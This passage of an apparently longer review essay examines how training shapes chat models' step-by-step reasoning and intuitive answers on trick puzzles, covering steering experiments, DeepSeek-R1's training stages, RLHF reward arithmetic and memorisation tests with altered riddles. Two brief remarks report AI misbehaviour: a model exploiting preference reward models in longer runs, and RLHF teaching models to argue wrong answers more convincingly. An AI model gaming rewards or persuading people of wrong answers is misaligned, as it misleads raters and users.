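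Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to measure what a reasoning model has that its base model lacks. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the software identified which kind of step the reasoning model was taking and pushed the base model towards it.

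If the hybrid does nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the steps and mainly failed to use them at the right time. For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models. With the largest, which has 32 billion parameters, the base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. The software steered only 11.5% of the hybrid's tokens. When random vectors replaced the learned ones, the hybrids did worse than the base model alone.

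For four models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the hybrids closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation can teach it new kinds of steps. They acknowledge that the figure may also be lower because their method is bad at finding the right vectors for imitation-trained models.

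The 76% needs some qualification. On the competition problems, the hybrids of the two larger models closed only about half to 60% of the gap, so a good part of those models' gains on harder maths came from something else. The reasoning model also runs beside the hybrid throughout, prompting it to take steps such as checking its work, and the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's choices. Other researchers disagree about the general claim. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which models trained with reinforcement learning produced solutions that were absent from their base models.

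Default reasoning, however, is mostly a matter of when a model uses the steps it already knows. A model may be able to write out the bat-and-ball calculation but still answer "10 cents" without doing so. Whether reinforcement learning can also teach new steps matters more for the hard problems given to later models than for puzzles that need only a subtraction and a halving.

### Following a model through its training

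Researchers could test directly where the habit arises by saving a model after every stage of training, asking each version the same questions without mentioning steps, and counting how often it reasons step by step. DeepSeek published scores for the stages of DeepSeek-R1, but not this count. The table gives the results on AIME 2024 and on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to chat requests.

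| Stage | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on rewritten reasoning | 59.0% | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and general answers | 78.1% | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with preference rewards added | 79.8% | 92.3 |

Rewarding correct answers raised the maths score by 15 points and slightly lowered the chat score. The last stage, which added scores from preference models, raised the chat score by almost 17 points and hardly changed the maths score. DeepSeek used the preference scores only for the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them in longer runs. DeepSeek had chosen the comparisons for its helpfulness reward model so that preferred and rejected answers were similar in length, which should have limited any push towards longer answers.

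Most developers now combine imitation and usefulness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 both start with example reasoning and then use reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then repeats both steps, using the model's own best answers as the new examples. This makes it hard to say which cause produced the habit, because the model is now imitating reasoning that earlier rewards selected.

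The open Olmo 3 models come closest to what a proper comparison needs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes three branches that start from the same base model:

- The Think branch begins with fine-tuning on about 2.3 million chains of thought, written by DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Training on preferences and then on checkable answers follows.
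- The Instruct branch starts from the fine-tuned Think model and continues with about 2.2 million examples from which the developers removed the reasoning.
- The RL-Zero branch skips all examples and preferences and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The study measures how varied these models' answers are, but the models would also suit a test of default reasoning. If the RL-Zero models write out steps when given a bare question and the base model doesn't, then the usefulness of the steps alone was enough to teach the habit. The Instruct branch could show whether a habit learned by imitation persists after training on millions of examples that don't show it. That branch also shows that a model's label can be misleading, because what looks like an ordinary chat model may have learned from millions of chains of thought earlier in its training.

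Reinforcement learning may make a model more likely to write words that begin a reasoning step. In examples from *ReMiT* (2026), a model gave words such as "First", "But", "So" and "Let" a much higher probability after reinforcement learning than it did after supervised fine-tuning alone. This could affect whether the model reasons, since in Wang and Zhou's experiment, changing only the first word was often enough to produce a worked solution instead of a guess. However, the *ReMiT* comparison covers only a few examples, and the earlier fine-tuning may already have taught the model to reason.

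### Why newer base models are a poor control

All the experiments that start from a base model depend on the assumption that it shows what a model does before anyone trains it to be an assistant. That was a fair assumption for GPT-3 in 2020, but it is less accurate for base models that came after ChatGPT, because the web now contains many answers written by chat assistants, including their working. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, but says it didn't include them on purpose.

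Qwen2.5, the base model behind many attempts to repeat R1-Zero, looks even less like a pure text predictor. Liu and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 models they tried answered every question, even without any formatting to signal that an answer should follow. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths benchmarks when given only the question, but 23.8% when four solved examples came first. Alibaba had included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in the maths models' base training, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the models learned from each pair as one continuous text. If so, the models had already been through something close to supervised fine-tuning.

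This weakens the claim of Venhoff and colleagues, because all four of their models trained only by reinforcement learning started from Qwen2.5. The steps that the base models were already able to perform could have come from an assistant's worked solutions. In that case, the seemingly natural ability that reinforcement learning brought out would partly be the result of earlier imitation.

Liu and colleagues also have experimental evidence that the text a model trains on before reinforcement learning matters. Reinforcement learning hardly improved the base version of Llama 3.2 3B at maths. The same reinforcement learning worked much better after the model was trained further on mathematical web text, either alone or together with maths questions joined to their solutions.

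By 2026, some developers were deliberately adding reasoning to the early stages of training. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on logical steps and several ways to solve a problem before fine-tuning. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes inserting generated thoughts into ordinary training text, so that the model learns to think while it is still learning to predict text. A base model trained this way could reason by default before anyone turned it into an assistant.

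### Which causes could have shaped ChatGPT?

Imitation is the most likely origin of ChatGPT's habit of writing out steps. OpenAI had trainers write new example conversations for ChatGPT, and fine-tuning on worked solutions was already a known method. ChatGPT wrote steps for maths problems but not for joining the last letters of words, where they would have helped a great deal. Copying worked maths solutions would explain this difference, whereas a broad reward for correct answers should have taught the model to write steps for the letters too. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the trainers' conversations contained any worked maths.

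Training on human preferences very probably added to the habit, given what OpenAI said about its trainers. The WebGPT comparisons are perhaps the nearest public equivalent of those trainers' rankings, because OpenAI collected them from people about a year earlier. Training on them more than doubled the length of answers, even though people preferred longer answers only slightly. But a preference for length could favour steps before the answer only if the model already wrote some of its solutions that way.

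Usefulness may have worked in a weak form. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT with automatically checked answers. Human raters can often tell whether the answer to a simple sum is right, though, and their rankings would pass some of that on to the reward model. Suppose the reward model approves of 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With the success rates from the two-style example, it would approve of

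The calculation gives 66% of stepwise answers (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 58% of direct ones (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5).

The difference is 8 points, compared with 40 when a computer checks every answer. It still favours steps, but a preference for long answers could easily have a stronger influence. Raters can also mistake a persuasive explanation for a correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers more convincingly, so people approved more answers even though hardly more were correct.

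Training on checked answers alone can stretch a model's reasoning to thousands of tokens because reasoning helps it answer correctly, but this is documented only for later models such as R1-Zero. ChatGPT's few lines of algebra can be explained without that effect. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, may even have discouraged long reasoning. DeepSeek notes that PPO penalises a model at every token for departing from its starting point. These penalties add up over a long answer and can keep answers from growing.

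## How could RLHF give a model better intuition?

When Hagendorff and colleagues allowed ChatGPT-4 only the shortest possible answer, it still solved 88% of the CRT puzzles. A habit of writing out steps can't explain this, because the model had no written steps to draw on. If human feedback contributed, it must have changed what the model writes when it answers immediately.

### Changing the first word of an answer

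A model's immediate answer depends on the probabilities that a single forward pass gives to first tokens. (If two answers start the same way, like "$0.05" and "$0.10", the first token that differs matters instead.) Reinforcement learning scores whole answers, but it adjusts the probability of every token in them, including the first. If answers to the Moses question that begin with "Noah" score higher than answers that begin with "Two", the model becomes more likely to begin with "Noah".

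The first token can also commit the model to an answer or let it do more computation before answering. If a model is asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid and begins its reply with "Antoni", it has already accepted the false premise that the building is in Madrid. ChatGPT-4's reply began "La Sagrada Familia is actually located in", which makes "Barcelona" easy to predict. That opening gave the model several more forward passes before it had to name a city, though it isn't a chain of thought. The older models usually replied with a short phrase or a single sentence, so some of the apparent improvement in intuition on the semantic illusions could come from a habit of answering in full sentences.

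### How much reward does it take to reverse an intuition?

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 5% to the right answer to a puzzle and 80% to the intuitive error. The odds of the right answer against the error are 1 to 16. Training has to multiply them by 16 × 16 = 256 to reverse them to 16 to 1.

At the optimum of the RLHF objective, derived earlier, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. The odds between two answers therefore change by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their rewards. Reversing them requires

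exp(Δ/β) = 256, so Δ = β × ln 256 ≈ 5.5β.

The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows the reward gap needed at three values of β, and how often raters would have to prefer the right answer for the reward model to learn that gap.

| β | Reward gap needed | Share of comparisons the right answer must win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 75% |
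| 1 | 5.5 | 99.6% |

If the penalty for departing from the original model is weak, a slight preference among raters is enough to take the model from almost always wrong on a question to almost always right. A strong penalty keeps the old answer in place unless the raters are almost unanimous. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a strong penalty would have preserved most of the model's errors.

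The visible answer changes even sooner, because Hagendorff and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, so the right answer only had to become more likely than the error. That requires a 16-fold change in their relative probability, or a reward gap of 2.8β. At β = 0.05, the right answer would need to win just 53% of comparisons. A gradual shift in probabilities can therefore look like a sudden jump from almost always wrong to almost always right.

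By the same calculation, raters who prefer the intuitive wrong answer would train the model to give it more often, and more than half of the people in the study gave that answer themselves. The formula also covers only one prompt at a time, but ChatGPT answered new puzzles correctly. If RLHF was responsible, it must have rewarded something that carries over from one question to another.

### Imitating people less

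The kind of writer a model imitates could carry over from RLHF to new questions. A base model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes. If most people would answer the bat-and-ball question with "10 cents", then "10 cents" is the best prediction, and a better predictor will make that mistake more reliably. Larger GPT-3 models were in fact more prone to intuitive errors than smaller ones.

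TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, measures this tendency with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. In the original tests, larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. But raters tend to prefer what a careful expert would write, so RLHF could make the model answer more like an expert than a typical writer. It wouldn't need to correct each misconception separately, because the model would draw on what it had already learned about how experts write.

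The early results fit this account. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. According to OpenAI's announcement of those models, supervised fine-tuning alone brought no improvement, so the gain seems to have come from reinforcement learning. Similarly, OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but improved greatly after RLHF.

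But text-davinci-003 was also trained with RLHF, and it still failed most of the trick questions. Answering in an expert's voice can help a model choose a fact over a myth when both appeared often in its training data, but it helps less with a new bat-and-ball puzzle, where the right number has to be calculated.

### Rewarding an objection

On the semantic illusions, text-davinci-003 already had the relevant knowledge in every case that counted as an intuitive error. Telling it to check the question for invalid assumptions tripled its share of correct answers.

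Training could have made that instruction unnecessary. A rater choosing between "Antoni Gaudí" and a reply that also corrects the city will probably prefer the second, and a preference for such corrections applies to questions on any subject. OpenAI also had a reason to encourage them, since it knew that InstructGPT had trouble with false premises. This is probably the most plausible way that RLHF improved ChatGPT's immediate answers. It can't explain the CRT results, though, because those puzzles contain no false premises.

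### Turning written steps into direct answers

A model might give better immediate answers to the CRT puzzles because it has learned to do calculations inside the forward pass that it once wrote out. People do something like this when they learn to drive. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried it on Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from Meta. The model first answered questions with a slow method that writes intermediate text. The researchers usually sampled several answers and kept the most common one, or discarded the question if the answers disagreed too much. They then deleted the intermediate text and fine-tuned the model on only the questions and final answers, so nobody had to supply correct answers.

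| | Direct answers before | Slow method | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion added | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging which of two answers is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The slow methods differed by task. For the letters and coins, the model first rephrased the question in more detail. For the trivia, it rewrote the question without the misleading opinion before answering. On the judging task, which measures agreement with people, it assessed the two answers on several criteria and combined the scores. This method took over 2,100 tokens on average, while the trained model needed four and agreed with people more often.

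Only part of the improvement came from the slow method. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers to the last-letters task, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5%, which accounts for more than half of the gain. On the coin task, adding "Flip means reverse" and a request for a yes-or-no answer raised the untrained model's score to 66.8%, so training may have partly taught the model what the question meant. The trained model still wrote about 50 tokens per coin question, enough for a short explanation.

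School maths is the clear failure. After learning from 7,461 problems and answers, the model did no better than when its input had included just eight problems with answers but no working. Only 57% of the training answers were correct, which probably contributed to the failure.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, had more success by removing the steps gradually. To multiply 12 by 34, a model first learns to write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. Training then deletes the first token of the working, then a few more, until only the question and answer remain. At each stage the model has to do more of the calculation without writing it down.

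With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. The written working for such a problem is 246 tokens long. When Deng and colleagues trained the same model without any steps, it solved 29% of four-digit problems and no nine-digit ones.

The gains on GSM8K were smaller. Mistral 7B got 51% right after gradual removal of the steps, compared with 38% when trained without steps and 68% when it could write them out. Phi-3, a model about half Mistral's size, improved only from 28% to 31% with gradual removal, but got 74% with written steps.

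The method was also fragile. On seven-digit multiplication, accuracy fell to zero partway through training before it recovered. When the researchers deleted 16 tokens per round instead of 8, or started deleting from the end of the working, accuracy never fully recovered.

### Is the result a calculation or a shortcut?

A model that no longer writes steps might still carry them out internally, or it might have found a pattern that usually gives the same answer. For multiplication, there is good evidence of a real calculation. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny two-layer network on four-digit multiplication, gradually removing the written steps. It got every test problem right, while the same network trained without steps got less than 1% right.

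Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, as a₀, a₁ and so on, and b₀, b₁ and so on. The hundreds digit of the product depends on

a₂b₀ + a₁b₁ + a₀b₂ + the carry from the tens.

Bai and colleagues found that the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text. When the network wrote the hundreds digit, the second layer looked up the positions that held the products it needed. The researchers could also estimate the running total, including the carry, from the network's activations, but much less accurately in the network trained without steps. That network had learned the first three digits and the last, but never the ones in between.

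Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found both outcomes. They trained a small GPT-2 to answer chains of additions and subtractions without writing out the intermediate steps. When the steps in each problem were always listed in the order of the calculation, the model solved every problem of the lengths it had trained on and nearly 90% of problems with two more steps. The researchers swapped activations between problems and confirmed that the model computed one intermediate result after another.

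When the lines came in random order, the model learned a shortcut instead. Take the problem

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b.

Combining the numbers in order, as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, gives 9, which is correct. But if the second line is b = 10 − a, the same method gives 6 + 2 − 10 + 4 = 2, when the correct answer is 6. On five-step problems, the model got at least 90% right when no line subtracted a variable and about 3% right when four lines did.

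Large commercial models had the same weakness. GPT-4o, answering directly, solved nearly all three-step problems without such subtractions but only about 30% of those with two. It did better on nine-step problems without them than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps can't have been the main difficulty. Problems with these subtractions resemble the bat-and-ball puzzle, since the obvious calculation is wrong. Lin and colleagues examined only GPT-4o's answers, not its internal workings.

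There is also evidence that models use shortcuts on questions that connect several facts. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that performance falls by nearly a factor of three when researchers remove the direct associations between the question and the answer. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to answer questions such as who taught somebody's father without writing out the steps, but that they need a lot of training data to do so.

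Removing steps can also make a model less reliable. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add up a list of numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The more written steps they removed, the worse the networks did on lists generated differently from the training lists. Wide networks also learned to skip steps better than deep ones of the same size. This suggests that the written steps didn't each move into a layer of their own, because depth should then have helped more.

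In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a small model that used six internal vectors in place of written steps, which gave it more computation than a single forward pass. They could find all the intermediate results in its activations for calculations with two or three steps, but usually only the last one or two for calculations with four or more.

The bat-and-ball puzzle takes only a subtraction and a halving, so a network could easily calculate the answer internally. But a model that used a shortcut such as "halve the tempting answer" would get the same score.

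### Could ChatGPT's training have had this effect?

RLHF doesn't deliberately remove steps. It rewards whole answers, so if a worked solution scores well, training strengthens the steps along with the result. OpenAI described nothing like the careful schedule that Deng and colleagues needed.

But Tsilivis and colleagues report that training on a single mixture of long and short chains of thought can be enough for a network to learn to answer without them. If ChatGPT's training examples included both worked solutions and bare answers to similar problems, it could have learned to skip the steps without anyone intending it.

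Theory helps explain why written steps would help so much in training. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a task like deciding whether an even or odd number of switches is on, when only certain switches count and the network isn't told which. Standard training on the final answers alone barely beats guessing unless there are an enormous number of examples. When the training includes steps, a network can learn to combine the relevant switches in pairs, then in fours, then in eights. Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified network can then learn to do one level of this calculation in each layer, and eventually answer in a single pass without writing the steps. A network may therefore be able to do a calculation that it could hardly have discovered from answers alone.

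ChatGPT doesn't seem to have absorbed much school maths in this way. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five example problems with direct answers, and it got only 3% of GSM8K right, compared with 62% when the examples included steps. This casts doubt on the 44% that Chen and colleagues measured for ChatGPT after a cue for an immediate answer. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but such a large gap probably arose because ChatGPT often wrote out steps despite the cue. If so, default reasoning explains nearly all of its success on school maths, and its better intuition was limited to shorter or more familiar problems.

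### Does this kind of training only change style?

Zhou and colleagues argued in *LIMA* (2023) that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in base training, and that fine-tuning and RLHF teach it which style and format to use. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers to be as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%.

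*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) supports this view. It compared each token in a Llama 2 chat model's answers with the base model's predictions given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's top-ranked token about 78% of the time and among its top three about 92% of the time. Most of the tokens outside the top three were stylistic, such as those in transitions and disclaimers.

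If this view is right, any better intuition in ChatGPT came from base training, and RLHF only got the model to use it. The results for text-davinci-003 fit this view well, because the model answered most of the machine and doubling puzzles correctly when its input included a few solved examples. A single forward pass could already produce the right answers, and the examples only had to get the model to use the right rule.

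The token comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The base model predicts each token from everything the chat model has written so far, so once the chat model has made a good start, the base model only has to continue it. A single token can also make a one-word answer right or wrong, and that token can easily be among the small share that change. *LIMA*'s comparisons have a similar weakness, because people's preferences depend on how an answer reads as well as on whether it is correct.

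The multiplication experiments also show that fine-tuning can add real abilities. GPT-2 Small couldn't multiply nine-digit numbers after training on answers alone, but it reached 99% accuracy after training that gradually removed the steps. That took 808,000 examples of a single type of problem. InstructGPT's fine-tuning used far fewer examples and seems to have involved little maths. If ChatGPT's was similar, it is much more likely to have brought out abilities the model already had than to have added new ones.

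### Size, maths and better data

Immediate answers could also have improved for reasons unrelated to RLHF. Larger models are often better at direct calculation. Deng and colleagues cite results for MathGLM, a family of models trained on arithmetic. The models' accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers without steps rose from 56% with 100 million parameters to 90% with 2 billion. GPT-2 Small, a fraction of that size, reached 95% after training that gradually removed the steps, so the training method can matter more than size. Bai and colleagues likewise found that increasing a network from two layers to 12 still left it solving less than 1% of its problems when trained without steps.

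Model size is an even less convincing explanation for the results on the trick puzzles, because the larger GPT-3 models made the intuitive error more often and ChatGPT-3.5 was probably no larger than text-davinci-003. Training on code doesn't explain the difference between those two models either, since both were trained on it.

Better data is harder to rule out, especially for GPT-4. In Deng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 answered 44% of the GSM8K problems correctly without steps, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5. On four-digit multiplication, GPT-4 scored only 4%, compared with 2% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may also have been larger, and four-digit multiplication is harder than most school problems, but a general improvement in mental arithmetic would probably have raised the multiplication score more. OpenAI had included problems from GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training, so some of GPT-4's better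 intuition may have come from practice on the same type of question.

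## Could the models simply have seen the puzzles before?

ChatGPT may have done well on the trick questions because it had learned how such questions work. All CRT puzzles of one type can be solved with the same rule, such as halving the tempting answer in the bat-and-ball puzzles. A model that has learned these rules can solve the puzzles without deliberating or having good intuition about anything else.

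### New names and numbers

Hagendorff and Fabi argued that writing new puzzles prevents contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions in training. New puzzles stop a model from repeating a stored answer such as "5 cents", but it can still use a stored method, because the method works for any names and numbers.

The new puzzles were also very similar to the original. The first 25 bat-and-ball puzzles in Hagendorff and colleagues' published list all follow the same sentence pattern. The difference in price is always a 1 or a 5, sometimes followed by zeros. If you ignore the decimal point, the 25 puzzles use only seven combinations of total and difference. One puzzle uses the original numbers with dollars in place of cents. In it, a boat and a potato cost $110 together, and the boat costs $100 more than the potato.

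Psychologists have a similar problem with people who have seen the puzzles before. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, psychologists disagree about how much earlier exposure helps and how long the effect lasts.

### Puzzles on which the template fails

A better test keeps the familiar wording but changes the structure, so that the original puzzle's correct answer is now wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total and the bat costs $1.00, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that applies the original puzzle's rule will halve the 10 and answer 5 cents.

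However, text-davinci-003 would pass this test, since it tended to subtract the two numbers whatever the question said. A third puzzle catches both mistakes. A bat and two balls cost $1.30 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than one ball. If a ball costs x cents, then

(x + 100) + 2x = 130, so 3x = 30 and x = 10.

| Puzzle | Just subtracting | Famous rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 cents | 5 cents | 5 cents |
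| Bat's price stated | 10 cents | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| Two balls | 30 cents | 15 cents | 10 cents |

Researchers have also tried milder changes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of tests from 2024. GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, changes the numbers in the school maths test GSM8K and adds irrelevant facts to some problems. Both changes lowered the scores of common models. Jiang and colleagues used well-known problems about probability and logic to test models for "token bias", a dependence on particular words. They changed names, mentioned celebrities or replaced words such as "all" with synonyms, and found evidence of the bias.

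A model that reasons well should cope with these changes, so a drop in its score is a bad sign. But the correct method stays the same, so a model that had memorised it could still do well. Changing the puzzles' structure is more informative.

### Altered reflection puzzles

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) made both kinds of change to the puzzles from the Hagendorff study. They tested five chat models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and told them to think step by step.

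The researchers first changed the numbers in the doubling puzzles. In one original puzzle, a virus doubles its victims every day and infects a whole city in 6 days, so it has infected half the city on day 5. The models averaged 86.8% on the originals. In the first altered version, the number of victims triples every day, and the question is when 1/27 of the city is infected. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, this happens three days before the end, on day 3. Accuracy fell to 68.5% on this version, to 53.1% when the number tripled every three days, and to 20.9% when letters replaced some of the numbers.

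These versions follow the same principle as the originals, as Ma and colleagues say, but they take more work, so part of the drop could come from difficulty. Difficulty with arithmetic can't be the main reason, though, because 93.2% of the errors in the first altered version came from using the wrong steps and only 6.8% from miscalculating.

Changing the structure had a much larger effect:

- In the doubling puzzles, the number now grew by the same amount each day. If it starts from zero and takes 6 days to reach everybody, it takes 3 days to reach half. Average accuracy fell from 86.8% to 12.5%, although simply halving the total, the usual mistake on the original, would now have been right.
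- In the machine puzzles, people who work together became people who walk together, and a larger group doesn't walk any further. GPT-4 fell from 94.0% to 33.3%.
- In the bat-and-ball puzzles, prices became distances along routes that partly overlap, so adding them counts the shared stretch twice. Average accuracy fell from 99.1% to 1.5%. In 95.9% of the wrong answers, the model had used the original method.

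The altered bat-and-ball puzzles are harder than the originals, and people's scores on them also fell, by 14%. But the people tested were five researchers from the same laboratory, so they are a weak comparison group.

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiments with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Changing the numbers in the puzzles no longer made much difference. On puzzles with a new structure, o1-preview scored only 10.0% despite reasoning at length, and 82.5% of its wrong answers were correct for the original puzzles.

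### Hard puzzles made easy

Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from some of the models.

| | Famous puzzle | Easy version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
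| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The last four are reasoning models. They did better on the easy versions than the other models did, but still scored 13 to 31 points lower on them than on the famous puzzles. The models differ in age and general ability, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

One of the puzzles starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between the sizes of any two groups by 0 or 3. To finish with one colour, the other two groups must both be empty, so the difference between them must be 0. The differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can't bring any of these to 0.

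The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can now pair up, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon. The reasoning model o1 correctly answered yes but never mentioned the pairing. Its response looks like careful deliberation, but most of it goes through the argument for the original puzzle. The model found that this argument no longer ruled out an all-maroon island and concluded that one was possible. That doesn't follow, because a result can pass this check and still be unreachable.

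Malek and colleagues found leftovers from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions and 76 of GPT-4o's. In 22 of its solutions, o1 gave a wrong answer and reproduced the solution to the original puzzle almost exactly.

To test whether the wording was responsible, the researchers rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting and the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on the rewritten puzzles. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, close to its 58% on the famous originals. But o1 rose only from 50% to 59%, well below its 77% on the originals, so the wording explains less of its trouble. On this smaller set, o3 did about as well on the easy versions (75%) as on the famous ones (73%), and slightly better on the rewritten ones (80%).

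Sometimes a reasoning model identifies the change in a puzzle but then rejects it. In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, a growing population of rabbits produces the Fibonacci sequence. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the first pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model without a reasoning mode got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, concluded that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and gave the usual sequence.

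Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same general pattern with 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best of the 11 models tested were almost perfect on the classic puzzles but did much worse on the altered ones. Prompting the models to think in a more structured way helped but didn't eliminate the gap. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, connect such mistakes to weakness in what psychologists call inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response when the situation has changed.

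### Seeing a trick where there is none

Recent models still make these mistakes when they answer directly. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no contradiction to explain.

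They gave nine models each question ten times and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, but 100 people averaged 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested how well the models had memorized the riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The table shows how many riddles some of the models completed almost exactly and how often they answered correctly.

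| | Completed from memory | Real riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |

When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of answering correctly were 43% higher on the real version and 24% lower on the altered one. This is the best evidence here that memory caused both the successes and the failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better on the altered riddles than the larger Opus 4.6, much as the smaller GPT-3 models had made fewer intuitive errors than the larger ones.

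But recalling the original riddles doesn't have to cause mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many as Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered ones right, compared with 47% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its success could be due to better intuition or to hidden reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a thinking mode, but they switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro did think before answering, we can learn little from its score about how well it answers immediately. The study also doesn't show how Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 would do with thinking switched on.

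The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, whereas the models knew many of the riddles by heart. Some of the altered questions are also strange. In one, a boat is full of people and there is more than one person on board, and the reader has to explain how that is possible. A reader could reasonably suspect a trick, because nobody would normally ask this. Most of the people still gave plain answers. They looked for a trick in 11.6% of the altered riddles, while the models did so in 49.7%.

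This matters because the test of semantic illusions included no harmless questions, and the altered riddles show that many models see tricks even in questions that have none. This is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT, though, because riddles are easy to recognise, while a question about who designed a church looks like any other question.

### Asking models to write new puzzles

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, avoided known puzzles differently, by asking models to write their own CRT questions. A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one, and couldn't copy a published CRT item. The models had to invent questions in half of the sessions and find existing trick questions from outside the CRT in the other half.

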